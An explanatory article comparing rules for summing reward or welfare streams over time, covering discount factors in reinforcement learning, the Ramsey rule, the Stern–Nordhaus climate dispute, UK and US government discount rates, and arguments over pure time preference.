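# Adding up reward or welfare over time: discounted, average and total return, and pure time preference

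## Streams of reward and streams of welfare

A stream is a series of amounts, each with a date. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, which arrives in instalments called rewards. Welfare economists and moral philosophers compare public choices by how well lives go under each, and those lives fall at different dates. Reinforcement learning and the study of welfare both need a rule for turning a stream into a single number, and the rule determines how a distant gain compares with a near one. The most common rule, which both fields call discounting, gives each later amount a little less weight than the one before it. The main alternatives add everything at full weight or take an average per unit of time.

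Economics and reinforcement learning share much of their algebra but mostly interpret it differently, and some of the same words mean different things in each field. For example, a "policy" is something like a tax schedule to an economist, but in reinforcement learning it is the agent's decision rule. The word has the reinforcement learning sense from here on.

### A bus engine

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A maintenance manager looks at a bus engine once per period. The engine is in one of two *states*, low or high mileage, and the manager has two *actions*, keeping the engine or replacing it. Keeping a low-mileage engine brings in 1, and with probability one half the engine has high mileage next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine brings in 0.2, and the mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5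 in either state and guarantees low mileage next period.

The numbers 1, 0.2 and −0.5 are the *rewards*, one per time step. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state, such as "replace when mileage is high, otherwise keep". The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), provided the next step depends only on the current state and action. If a second engine wore out faster than the first, this condition would fail with only two states, and the modeller would have to add the engine's history to the state.

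Each policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, starting now. The *return* is the single number that comes from adding up that stream under some rule. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the formulas for an endless process, and with a finite version added there are four rules to know:

- **Finite total:** r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎. There are T steps and nothing after the last one counts. This is a *finite horizon*.
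- **Infinite total:** the same sum with no last step.
- **Discounted sum:** r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and below 1. A reward t steps away gets multiplied by γ to the power t.
- **Long-run average:** the total over T steps divided by T, as T grows without limit. Its other name is the *gain*.

Both totals are *total return* in the sense that they count every reward at full weight. When rewards depend on chance, as with the engine, each rule applies to the expected value.

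Suppose a low-mileage engine always lasts exactly two periods, which is its average life. A manager who replaces the engine at high mileage gets rewards of 1, 1 and −0.5, repeated for ever. A manager who never replaces it gets 1, 1 and then 0.2 in every period after that.

| Rule | Replace at high mileage | Never replace |
|---|---|---|
| Total over 6 steps | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Infinite total | no finite value | no finite value |
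| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 5.52 | 3.52 |
| Long-run average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The infinite total is the most natural of the four rules, but it cannot rank the managers in this ordinary example. Both sums grow without bound, even though the first manager is 2 ahead after twelve steps and the lead keeps growing. The finite total always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on the horizon. With a horizon of three steps the order reverses, 1.5 against 2.2, because the first manager has just paid for a new engine and has not yet benefited from it. Temporary gains or losses do not affect the average, so a single bonus of 1,000 in the first period would not change either entry in the last row.

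The discounted sum stays finite whenever the rewards are bounded. The discounted value of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state, a relation called the Bellman equation. With the randomness back in, and γ = 0.9, Rawat gives the best policy a value of 5.34 starting from low mileage and 4.31 from high. The second value follows from the first, since replacing the engine gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31. Keeping the worn engine for one more period and then returning to the best policy gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, which is less, so the manager should replace it.

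### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

With γ = 0.99, the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on, which add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100. Researchers often call this sum the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent still gives weight to. Dewanto and Gallagher show that if a process stops at each step with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. In that case, 1/(1−γ) is the average number of steps before the process stops.

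For γ = 0.99, the horizon is only roughly 100 steps, because the weights decline smoothly rather than dropping to zero there. A reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, and about 37 per cent of the total weight lies at that distance or further. A constant reward stream would therefore get more than a third of its return from steps past the horizon. It is often easier to think about the point where the weight falls to half, which comes after 69 steps.

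How long sixty-nine steps last depends on the length of each step. They take 69 seconds for an agent that acts once a second, about three and a half seconds for one that acts twenty times a second, and about ten weeks for one that places an order each morning. Readers therefore need both γ and the step length to work out how quickly an agent discounts reward in real time.

### Welfare, consumption and two different rates

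A *welfare stream* records how well people's lives are going at each date, added up over everyone alive then. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, gives the formula that most economists start from. Written with separate periods, as Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a preprint of the same survey, does in a footnote, it is:

V = Σₜ Δ(t) × Σᵢ w(i, t)

Here w(i, t) is the welfare of person i in period t, and Δ(t) is the weight given to that period. The inner sum adds up the welfare of the people alive in each period, and the outer sum adds up the weighted totals across periods. The formula has the same form as a discounted return, with Δ(t) in place of γ to the power t, but it does not require discounting, since Δ(t) could be 1 in every period.

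The *rate of pure time preference*, δ, is the yearly rate at which Δ falls. If δ is constant, then Δ(t) = exp(−δt), with t in years. "Pure" means that later welfare gets less weight only because it comes later. For example, someone shows pure time preference if they give less weight to a toothache in 2100 than to an equally bad one today, but not if they give less weight to a meal in 2100 because people will be better fed by then.

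Governments rarely work with welfare directly. They compare costs and benefits in money, or more exactly in *consumption*, which economists extend to unpriced goods such as clean air if they can estimate a price. Governments therefore use a second rate, the *social discount rate* r, which is the yearly rate at which they mark down future consumption. Suppose a society can give up k units of consumption today to get one unit t years from now. The largest k for which the exchange is worthwhile is the discount factor for consumption, which equals exp(−rt) if the rate is constant.

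Welfare and consumption come apart because an extra unit of consumption does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Let consumption per head grow at a rate g, and let the welfare from one extra unit fall by about η per cent whenever consumption rises by 1 per cent. After t years of growth the extra unit yields only exp(−ηgt) as much welfare as it would today. Multiply that by the weight exp(−δt) that welfare at that date receives, and the largest acceptable sacrifice is k = exp(−(δ + ηg)t). Matching the exponents gives the *Ramsey rule*:

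r = δ + ηg

- **r** is the social discount rate, and it applies to consumption.
- **δ** is the rate of pure time preference, and it applies to welfare.
- **η** says how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the good that one more unit does; at η = 2 it cuts it to a quarter.
- **g** is the growth rate of consumption per head.

People often mistake the social discount rate, r, for the rate of pure time preference, δ. Suppose δ is zero, so that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, while η = 1 and g = 2 per cent. Then r is 2 per cent, and a unit of consumption a century away has a weight of only 0.14. The weight is low because people will then be about 7.4 times as rich, so an extra unit will do each of them about a seventh as much good. If consumption were instead going to shrink by 1 per cent a year, the same δ and η would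 give a rate of minus 1 per cent, and later consumption would count for more than present consumption.

Small differences in r produce large differences in weight over long periods. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagree about how much climate policy is worth its cost, and Greaves traces the dispute almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4 per cent for Stern and 5 per cent for Nordhaus. At those rates, a benefit a century away has a weight of 0.25 for Stern and 0.007 for Nordhaus, so it would have to be about 37 times larger to justify the same outlay for Nordhaus.

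The formula makes several simplifications, which Greaves acknowledges. The standard version treats everyone alive at a given date as having the same consumption. It takes population size as given, so it does not determine whether a future with more people is better. It also values a life by adding up its moments, so it cannot account for the view that a life that improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse order.

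### Converting between γ and δ

Reinforcement learning attaches its discount to a step, and welfare economics attaches it to a year. The conversion needs the length of a step in years:

γ = exp(−δ × length of a step in years)

To go the other way, take minus the natural logarithm of γ and divide by the length of the step.

| Step | γ | δ per year | Half weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.99 | about 32 million per cent | 69 seconds |
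| 1 day | 0.99 | 367 per cent | 69 days |
| 1 day | 0.99996 | 1.5 per cent | 46 years |
| 1 year | 0.985 | 1.5 per cent | 46 years |
| 1 year | 0.999 | 0.1 per cent | 693 years |

The first row would be absurd as a view about welfare, but it may be a sensible setting for a balancing robot, since most of what matters to staying upright happens within a minute.

At δ = 1.5 per cent, welfare 100 years from now has a weight of about 0.22, and welfare 1,000 years from now has a weight of about 0.0000003. At δ = 0.1 per cent, the weights are about 0.90 and 0.37. Stern's 2007 review of climate economics uses the 0.1 per cent rate, though Greaves points out that it represents the risk of extinction there, not pure time preference.

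Two practical pitfalls follow from the formula. If an agent is made to act ten times as often and γ stays at 0.99, its half-weight point falls from 69 seconds to 7. Keeping the same time preference requires raising γ to about 0.999. Patient agents also need γ specified to many decimal places. With daily steps, a yearly δ of 1.5 per cent gives a γ that rounds to 1.0000 at four decimals, which removes the discounting.

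The formula also assumes that the reward stands for welfare. If it stands for money, as with the bus engine, the rate that corresponds to γ is a discount rate on money. Dewanto and Gallagher mention this reading, in which (1−γ)/γ is an interest rate, equal to 11 per cent per period at γ = 0.9. The notation can also be confusing, because many economists write β for the discount factor and some write δ, which in reinforcement learning usually denotes a prediction error. Readers can usually tell which meaning is intended by checking whether a quoted δ is close to 0 or close to 1.

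### Where the rules came from

The welfare side begins with Ramsey (1928), who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones and called discounting them "ethically indefensible". Because he imagined a community that goes on for ever, the sum of its enjoyment would have had no finite value. He therefore added up the amounts by which enjoyment fell short of a maximum he named Bliss, and minimised that sum. The resulting rule for saving was demanding. On his illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. The discounting formula now named after him derives from the second half of the paper, where he lets the community discount utility, the economists' word for welfare in this setting. He warns there that the discount rate on utility differs from the rate on money,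 and shows that along the best path the value of an extra pound of spending must fall each year at the rate of interest minus the discount rate on utility. Writing that rate of fall as ηg gives the Ramsey rule.

In 1937, Paul Samuelson used the discounted sum to model a single person's choices, more or less in passing. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he wanted to measure utility and thought he could infer it from how someone spreads spending over time. To do this, he had to assume that the person maximises a sum of utilities, each discounted at a constant rate. He called this assumption "completely arbitrary" in his 1937 paper, but economists used it as their working model for much of the century.

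In engineering, this work began with decisions made in stages. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described systems that have a state at each time and call for a decision at certain times. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, studied a recurrence that had come up in an equipment replacement problem. His book of the same year explained the advantage of a recursion that handles one stage at a time. A ten-stage problem with ten options per stage has ten billion combinations, and checking them all at one per second would take about 2.8 million hours. Ronald Howard's 1960 book covered processes of indefinite duration and ranked policies by average reward, with examples including taxi dispatch and car replacement. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, defined the discounted problem in the form still taught today. Once a day, the decision maker observes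 the state, chooses an action and receives an income, and a unit of income n days away is valued at βⁿ. Blackwell treated the undiscounted problem as the limit when β approaches 1. Reinforcement learning adopted this framework for problems in which the transition probabilities are unknown and the agent has to learn from samples.

### Who receives the stream

In the bus example, every reward counts toward a single score. The designer specifies the reward and the agent's policy is supposed to make the return large. The model does not have to include anyone who enjoys the early rewards or goes without the late ones. Discounting is a mistake in this case only if it leads to behaviour the designer did not want.

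Samuelson's individual is a different case, because the same person spends early and lives with the result. In a welfare stream, these may be different people. Greaves describes climate policy this way: the people who would pay are largely those alive now in fairly rich countries, and those who would gain are mostly in poorer countries or not yet born. A δ above zero then gives some people's welfare less weight than others' because of when they live. Whether anything can justify that is a moral question that no conversion formula can answer.

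Ramsey may have kept the two cases apart. In an after-dinner talk at Cambridge, before the 1928 paper, he spoke as someone who discounts the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) report the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper concerned the public one, which would remove the conflict between them. According to the encyclopedia's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Ramsey also took future population numbers as given in the paper, so the same number of people exist whatever the nation saves.

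### The order of the decisions

Someone who has to choose a rule, or judge one already in use, can save work by taking the questions in this order:

1. What does the discount factor stand for? It may be a risk of stopping, an interest rate, a computational convenience or a view about welfare, and each calls for different evidence.
2. If welfare is at stake, should later welfare count for less at all?
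3. Can one reward per step and one discount factor express the judgement in the first place?
4. If later reward is to count the same, which of the undiscounted rules can still rank endless streams?
5. Does the choice change the best action in the case at hand? Where it does not, the argument can stop.
6. Will the agent still follow the plan when the later steps fall due?
7. How long should the horizon be, and what does an agent do when it is too short?
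8. Does the training procedure optimise the rule that the designer wrote down?

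## Find out what the discount factor stands for

The bus engine example gives no reason for the manager's discount factor of γ = 0.9. There may be a one in ten chance each period that the company closes. Money invested elsewhere may grow by 11 per cent a period. The owners may prefer to have their profits early, or the 0.9 may be there because the problem is easier to solve with a γ below 1. The calculated best policy is the same in all these cases, but the reasons for trusting it differ, and so does the right response when circumstances change.

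| What γ encodes | A question that identifies it | Evidence about its size |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for earlier welfare | Would a later benefit still count for less if it were certain to arrive and went to someone equally well off? | Moral argument, or the wishes of the person whose welfare it is |
| A chance that the stream ends | Would the discount vanish if the stream were guaranteed to go on? | Failure records, mortality tables, estimates of catastrophe |
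| Growth or interest | Would the discount vanish if nobody were going to be richer and money could not be invested? | Growth forecasts, rates of return |
| A device for the computation | Would the designer set γ to 1 if data and computing time were free? | Trials with several values of γ |

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how biology, economics and machine learning handle the choice between a reward now and a larger one later. It traces discounting to impatience, to hazards, and to changes in the standard people use to measure a reward, such as inflation or economic growth. It notes that reinforcement learning researchers mostly treat the discount factor as a setting chosen for computational convenience.

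Several of these can apply at once, and their rates then add up, so you can't work out the separate rates from the discount factor alone. For example, impatience of 0.5 per cent a year, a hazard of 1 per cent and a growth effect of 2 per cent add up to 3.5 per cent, or a yearly γ of 0.9656.

The agent's behaviour may not show what the discount factor stands for either, because, as Tannira and Bettencourt show, slower growth in the rewards produces the same choices as faster discounting. Their rule for a single decision is to wait as long as the reward is growing at a higher percentage rate than the discount rate. Take a plot of trees that gains one cubic metre of timber a year. At age 20 it is growing at 5 per cent a year, so an owner with a 5 per cent discount rate fells it then, whether the 5 per cent is impatience or the yearly risk of a fire that destroys the plot. The owner's choices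 differ only when somebody offers to build a firebreak that halves the risk of fire. If the 5 per cent is fire risk, the firebreak moves the best felling age to 40 and doubles the expected harvest, from 7.4 to 14.7 cubic metres. If it is impatience, the firebreak is a waste of money.

For an engineer, the most important distinction is the one Dewanto and Gallagher make between a γ that is part of the environment, like the transition probabilities, and a γ that is part of the solution method. Changing the first kind changes the problem. The engineer can tune the second kind, but then the discounted return is a poor measure of success, because the engineer can raise the return just by raising γ.

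### A chance that the stream ends

The link between discounting and random ending takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the agent collects r₀ for certain, and after every step the process stops with probability 1−γ. Let T be the number of rewards it collects before the stop. To collect r₁ the process has to survive one chance of stopping, to collect r₂ it has to survive two, and in general the probability of collecting the reward t steps away is γ to the power t. Now write the random total as an endless sum in which each reward is multiplied by 1 if the process is still running and by 0 if it is not. Taking expectations term by term gives:

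E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎] = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The left side counts every reward at full weight, so the discounting on the right comes entirely from the chance of stopping before a reward arrives. The term-by-term step is valid when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. If the rewards are random, the r's on the right stand for their expected values, and the stopping time must be independent of the rewards.

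The identity therefore holds only if the chance of stopping is the same at every step, regardless of the state or the agent's actions, and there is no reward after the stop. It also holds only for expected values. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the total reward from a randomly ending run has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 99.5, and half of all runs end within 69 steps. Someone who lives through only one run has reason to care about that spread.

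A hazard that is constant but unknown does not produce a constant γ. Suppose the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent. For next year, the average of 3 per cent is about right. Over a century, the probability of survival is 0.37 with the low hazard and 0.007 with the high one. These average to 0.19, the same as a constant hazard of only 1.7 per cent. This is because a stream that is still running after a hundred years almost certainly had the low hazard. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the general version. When the possible hazards follow a gamma distribution, a bell-like or steadily falling curve over positive numbers, the weights fall along a hyperbola. The discount rate then declines with distance in time, and plans made with a declining rate may not last.

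### When the agent can change the hazard

Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a single γ may misrepresent random endings that depend on states or actions. The error can be large enough to reverse a decision. In the table below, an agent earns about 1 per step and has four options. The fourth column has the correct expected total, which is the reward per step divided by the chance of ending. The last column has the value computed with γ fixed at 0.99, based on the original 1 per cent hazard.

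| Option | Reward per step | Chance of ending per step | Expected total | Value at fixed γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Free safety measure | 1 | 0.5% | 200 | 100 |
| Safety measure costing 0.1 per step | 0.9 | 0.5% | 180 | 90 |
| Faster but more dangerous | 1.1 | 2% | 55 | 110 |

Halving the hazard doubles the value of the stream, but the agent with the fixed γ counts no gain from it. It will reject a safety measure that reduces its reward per step at all, although the measure is worth taking for a reduction of up to 0.5, half the agent's reward. It picks the worst of the four options. Further training would not correct this, because the agent is maximising exactly the objective it was given.

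The designer can fix this by moving the hazard out of γ and into the model. They add an end state with zero reward, which the process enters with a probability h that depends on the current state and action. In the Bellman equation, the value of an action is then the reward now plus (1−h) times the expected value of the next state, given that the process survives. Any remaining discounting needs some other justification.

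A designer can just as easily count a hazard twice. A simulated robot's run may already end when the robot falls over, and the designer may add γ = 0.99 to account for the risk of falling. With a 1 per cent chance of a fall per step, the weight on each further step is 0.99 × 0.99, and the reward stream is worth about 50 instead of 100. Halving the chance of a fall then raises the value to about 67, a gain of a third, when without the extra discount it would double the value. The agent still has a reason to avoid falling, but a much weaker one than it should have.

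### A device for the computation

Many reinforcement learning problems involve no impatience, no random ending and no interest. In a video game, for example, a point counts the same whenever the player scores it. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting in such problems artificial, and the usual reasons for it are arithmetic and statistical.

The simplest is that it keeps the sums finite, as with the bus engine.

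A less obvious benefit of discounting is that it helps a program find the values of states. The program starts with a guess for every state and improves the guesses in repeated sweeps. In each sweep, the *Bellman update* calculates, for every action available in a state, the reward now plus γ times the expected guess for the next state, and keeps the highest result as the new guess. For the bus engine with γ = 0.9 and initial guesses of zero, the first sweep gives 1 for low mileage and 0.2 for high, and the second gives 1.54 and 0.40. The true values are 5.34 and 4.31, so the larger of the two errors falls from 5.34 to 4.34 and then to 3.91.

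The errors have to shrink with each sweep. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, the reward now for a given action is the same under both, and the expected values of the next state differ by at most d. Multiplying by γ reduces that difference to at most γd. Since each action's score differs by at most γd, the best score does too. One sweep therefore shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of guesses to at most γ times its previous size, which makes the update a *contraction*. The true values are the only set of guesses that the update leaves unchanged, so the largest error in any other set also shrinks to at most γ times its previous size with each sweep, wherever the program starts.

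This argument fails when γ = 1. If the guess for every state starts 10 too high, every new guess is still 10 too high after the sweep. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the basic version of the procedure, run without γ, may never converge. Methods for average reward avoid this, but unlike discounted methods, they need to know or assume something about the structure of the problem, such as whether the process can settle into separate groups of states that it never leaves.

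The guarantee gets weaker as γ rises. Reducing the error to 1 per cent of its starting value takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999.

A lower γ also gives an agent that learns from experience steadier estimates from the same amount of data. The agent estimates returns from samples, and each extra reward in the sum adds randomness. If every reward has independent noise with a variance of 1, the discounted return has a variance of 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999.

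The drawback of a lower γ is *bias*, an error that more data will not remove. Consider an action that gains 1 now and loses 3 fifty steps later. Its true effect is a loss of 2. At γ = 0.99 the estimate is a loss of 0.8, which is too small but has the right sign. At γ = 0.9 the estimate is a gain of 0.98, so the agent will quickly and reliably learn to take the harmful action. In an experiment by Dewanto and Gallagher with Q-learning, a common method that learns the value of each action from experience, high values of γ slowed learning and low values led to worse policies.

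If γ is used only for computational reasons, the designer should try several values and score the resulting policies on the task's actual objective, such as points per game. The best γ for training may well be lower than the one that describes the goal. It also changes with the amount of data and the algorithm, so a value copied from a published experiment is a poor guide to how much the future matters in a new problem.

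### Growth and interest

Economists discount for a reason that doesn't apply to the video game, and it caused a long misunderstanding with philosophers. In *Discounting the Future*, Broome (1994) says the misunderstanding arose because economists typically discount commodities, the goods people buy and sell, while philosophers who object to discounting are usually thinking of well-being. He thinks most people on both sides would agree once they understood each other.

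Broome explains why economists trust commodity prices so much. Suppose an hour's work pays $10 and a bottle of wine costs $5. Anyone who would rather have two more bottles than one more free hour can work an extra hour and buy them. As people get more wine and have less free time, this preference weakens, and they stop when two bottles and one hour are worth the same to them. Prices therefore show how everyone trades off the last bottle against the last hour. An interest rate is also a price, because it sets how much people can buy next year by giving up goods this year. If £100 saved today buys £105 worth of goods in a year's time, people adjust their saving until the last £100 now and the extra £105 then are worth the same to them.

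But the argument works only if the people who make the sacrifice also get the benefit. Broome imagines a project that makes wine with forced, unpaid labour and gives the bottles to other people. It may produce more than two bottles an hour and so pass the market test. Yet we can't tell from the prices whether the drinkers gain more than the workers lose, because nobody in the market made that exchange. Public projects with costs now and benefits in a hundred years have much the same problem. So the interest rate is good evidence about how people spread spending over their own lives, but much weaker evidence about trades between generations.

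Interest rates also matter as the return on alternative projects. Greaves separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a project is better than consuming the money now, and whether it is better than some other investment. Suppose the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 2 per cent, a sea wall returns 3 per cent, and other, unfunded projects would return 5 per cent. Building the wall is better than consuming the money, but funding one of the other projects is better still. A society with unfunded 5 per cent projects is investing too little. If it invested the right amount, the Ramsey rate and the return on alternative projects would be the same.

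### Stern and Nordhaus

The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over climate policy is a good test of this way of sorting the discount factor's roles, because it involves all of them except computation. Greaves lists the numbers each economist put into the Ramsey rule.

| | δ | η | g | r = δ + ηg | Loss of 1 million in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 247,000 |
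| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 6,700 |

The two rates differ by 3.6 percentage points, of which only 0.9 come from δ and 2.7 from ηg. Over a century, the difference in δ makes the loss worth 2.5 times as much for Stern, and the difference in ηg makes it worth 15 times as much, which multiply to give the 37-fold gap. Nordhaus's δ is also often quoted as 1.5 per cent, which raises his rate to 5.5 per cent. The loss is then worth about 4,100 and the gap is sixty-fold, of which δ accounts for a factor of 4.

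So most of the disagreement is about how fast people will get richer and how much less an extra pound will then benefit them. Philosophers have concentrated on δ, but Mintz-Woo (2021) argues in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* that η deserves more of their attention. He gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5 per cent for δ and 0.5 to 4 for η. At 2 per cent growth, raising η from 1 to 2 adds two percentage points to the social discount rate, while raising δ from the bottom of its range to the top adds 1.5.

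Stern's discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year stands for the risk of extinction, which comes to about 10 per cent over a century. Greaves reports that Stern accepted the ethical case for counting later welfare equally, and that the risk covers only causes unrelated to climate change. The random-ending identity justifies discounting by this risk. The right way to challenge the figure is with evidence about asteroids, wars and diseases.

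Mintz-Woo has a different objection, that Stern's own reasoning implies a higher rate. Extinction is only one of the outside events that can stop a policy from delivering its benefits. People might abandon a stretch of coast for other reasons and leave its sea wall protecting nobody. If such events raise the annual rate by 0.5 percentage points, the weight on a benefit a century away falls from 0.90 to 0.55. The objection seems right within limits, but these risks are specific to particular projects. An analyst who included them in δ would also discount the benefits of forests and vaccine programmes for risks that apply to sea walls.

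The error from the earlier table can also occur here, if δ stays fixed when a policy changes the extinction risk. Suppose welfare stays at the same level each year for as long as people exist, with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent. The expected total is 1,000 years' worth of welfare, and halving the risk permanently makes it 2,000. Removing the risk for one year is worth about one year of the whole world's welfare. If δ stays at 0.1 per cent, the calculation gives both reductions no value. Stern avoids this error because he limited the rate to risks that climate policy does not affect. Anyone who used his 0.1 per cent to evaluate asteroid defence would leave out the benefit of lowering the extinction risk.

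Nordhaus objected to the whole procedure because he held that the discount rate on goods is the real return on capital, which should be observed in markets. He cited figures of around 6 per cent. On his view, Stern's numbers could not all be right. Matching a market return of even 4 per cent would take a δ of 2.7 per cent with Stern's η and g, or an η of 3 with his δ and g. Mintz-Woo calls this approach *descriptivism*, and the alternative of choosing the parameters partly on moral grounds *prescriptivism*. Greaves reports the reply that market returns match the Ramsey rule only if society already saves the right amount and investors bear all the costs they cause. Investors do not bear the cost of climate change, so markets are an odd place to look for the rate at which to judge it. Nordhaus's figures are still a fair guide to what the same money could earn elsewhere.

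### What governments use

The UK government publishes its rate in components, which makes it unusually easy to check what the rate stands for. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance from the finance ministry that supplements its *Green Book* on appraising public projects, builds up the standard rate of 3.5 per cent like this:

- **Pure time preference, 0.5 per cent.** The plausible range that the guidance cites runs from 0 to 1 per cent.
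- **Catastrophic risk, 1 per cent.** This allows for unpredictable events, such as natural disasters, that have no direct connection with the project, plus a small premium because benefits tend to be larger when incomes are higher.
- **Growth, 2 per cent.** Expected consumption growth of 2 per cent a year is multiplied by an η of 1.

The 1 per cent is ten times Stern's extinction risk. If it were the yearly chance that everything ends, society would have a 63 per cent chance of ending within a century, so the figure must mostly cover smaller misfortunes.

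HM Treasury discounts effects on health and life at 1.5 per cent a year, a rate that covers only impatience and risk. It leaves out the growth component because an extra year of life does not yield less welfare when incomes rise. A benefit 30 years away has a weight of 0.64 if it is a health benefit and 0.36 if it is money.

The standard rate falls to 3 per cent after year 30 and to 2.5 per cent after year 75 because the future values of its components are uncertain. HM Treasury, citing Stern, also requires a second calculation without pure time preference for projects longer than 50 years. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much wealth the 0.5 per cent for pure time preference transfers from future generations to the present one.

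An independent review commissioned by the Treasury may change much of this. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a standard rate of 3 per cent. They keep δ at 0.5 per cent, raise η to 1.25 and lower growth to 1.5 per cent, then subtract 0.5 percentage points for rare economic disasters, which gives 1.875 per cent. They also consider a survey, international practice and the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which are slightly above 2 per cent, and settle on 2 per cent for a risk-free benefit. They add 1 percentage point for ordinary projects because the benefits of those projects tend to shrink when the economy does.

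The existing formula adds 1 percentage point to the rate for catastrophe, and the proposed one subtracts 0.5 for disaster. Both signs can be right, because an event that ends the stream makes a later benefit less likely to reach anyone, while one that leaves people alive but much poorer makes the same benefit more valuable to them. An analyst who writes "catastrophic risk" could mean either kind of event.

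For projects that pay off most in bad times, such as pandemic preparedness, Freeman and Groom propose a rate of 1.5 per cent. This lower rate reflects how badly off people will be when the benefits arrive. Analysts still have to count any reduction in the chance of a pandemic as a benefit, for the reason illustrated by the agent with the fixed γ. Freeman and Groom would also abolish the separate health rate. Analysts would put a money value on health, let that value grow by about 2 per cent a year and discount it like anything else. Under the current rates this changes almost nothing, since 3.5 minus 2 gives 1.5 per cent, the same as the health rate. Freeman and Groom would also drop the second calculation without δ and have analysts report the undiscounted benefits of long projects year by year, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately.

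| Rates applied | Loss of 1 million in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|
| Green Book, standard | 51,000 |
| Green Book, without pure time preference | 77,000 |
| Green Book, health | 276,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard | 78,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, projects that pay off in bad times | 339,000 |

The review, dated 30 June 2026, is not government policy. HM Treasury has published a formal response, listed under its *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). Anyone preparing an appraisal should check that response before relying on the February figures.

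The United States has based its discount rates on market returns. From 2003, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance for analysing federal regulations, Circular A-4, called for calculations at both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate approximated the return on government debt, and the higher one the pre-tax return on private capital. A revision in November 2023 replaced both with 2 per cent, also based on government debt, and set lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 an executive order directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. At 3 per cent the loss of 1 million in a century is worth about 52,000 today, and at 7 per cent about 1,150. The circular doesn't state δ separately for either rate, so a reader cannot tell from its numbers how much of the reduction, if any, comes from caring less about later people.

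## Decide whether later welfare should count for less

Once risk, growth, interest and computing time are accounted for separately, pure time preference (δ) is the only part of a discount that still needs defending. Suppose a health service can prevent a painful illness in one person this year, or the same illness in several people in 2100 who will be no richer than people are now. Both treatments are certain to work. If δ is 1.5 per cent, the service should treat the one person this year unless it could treat more than three people in 2100, but if δ is zero, it should treat the people in 2100 even if there are only two of them.

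### The argument for equal weight

Greaves lists supporters of a zero rate from Henry Sidgwick in 1890, through Ramsey, to John Broome and Partha Dasgupta in recent decades. Their main argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. Two equal gains in welfare differ in value only if the people who receive them differ in some way that matters morally, such as need or desert.
2. The date at which someone lives is not, in itself, a difference of that kind.
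3. Equal gains at different dates therefore have equal value, so δ is zero.

Premise 2 is hard to deny when stated that baldly. *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?* (Mogensen 2022) quotes the philosopher Simon Caney, who points out that living later makes nobody less deserving and nobody's needs less pressing. Some people who reject utilitarianism also accept equal weight, although Nordhaus attributed Stern's belief in it to the British utilitarian tradition. Caney rejects utilitarianism, and so did John Rawls, probably its best-known critic, who also saw no grounds for discounting future well-being.

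Tyler Cowen gives a different argument, which Greaves also reports. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and living in the next would be slightly better for her and make no difference to anyone else. It is hard to see how her living later would make the world worse. Yet at a δ of 1 per cent, a life worth 110 that starts in a hundred years has a weighted value of only about 40, while a life worth 100 that starts today keeps its full value of 100. The example is strange because hardly anyone could have lived in either of two centuries, though a frozen embryo comes close.

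Discounting also raises a problem about past welfare. If δ applies backwards as well as forwards, then at a rate of 1 per cent a death 500 years ago was about 150 times as bad as a death today. If it applies only forwards, people's judgements change as time passes. Greaves imagines Ben, who gives each further day 60 per cent less weight than the one before but counts today and all past days equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because 0.4 is more than 2 × 0.16. On Wednesday he regrets this, as he could have predicted on Monday. Greaves thinks such predictable regret is arguably less serious than making a plan that one expects to abandon.

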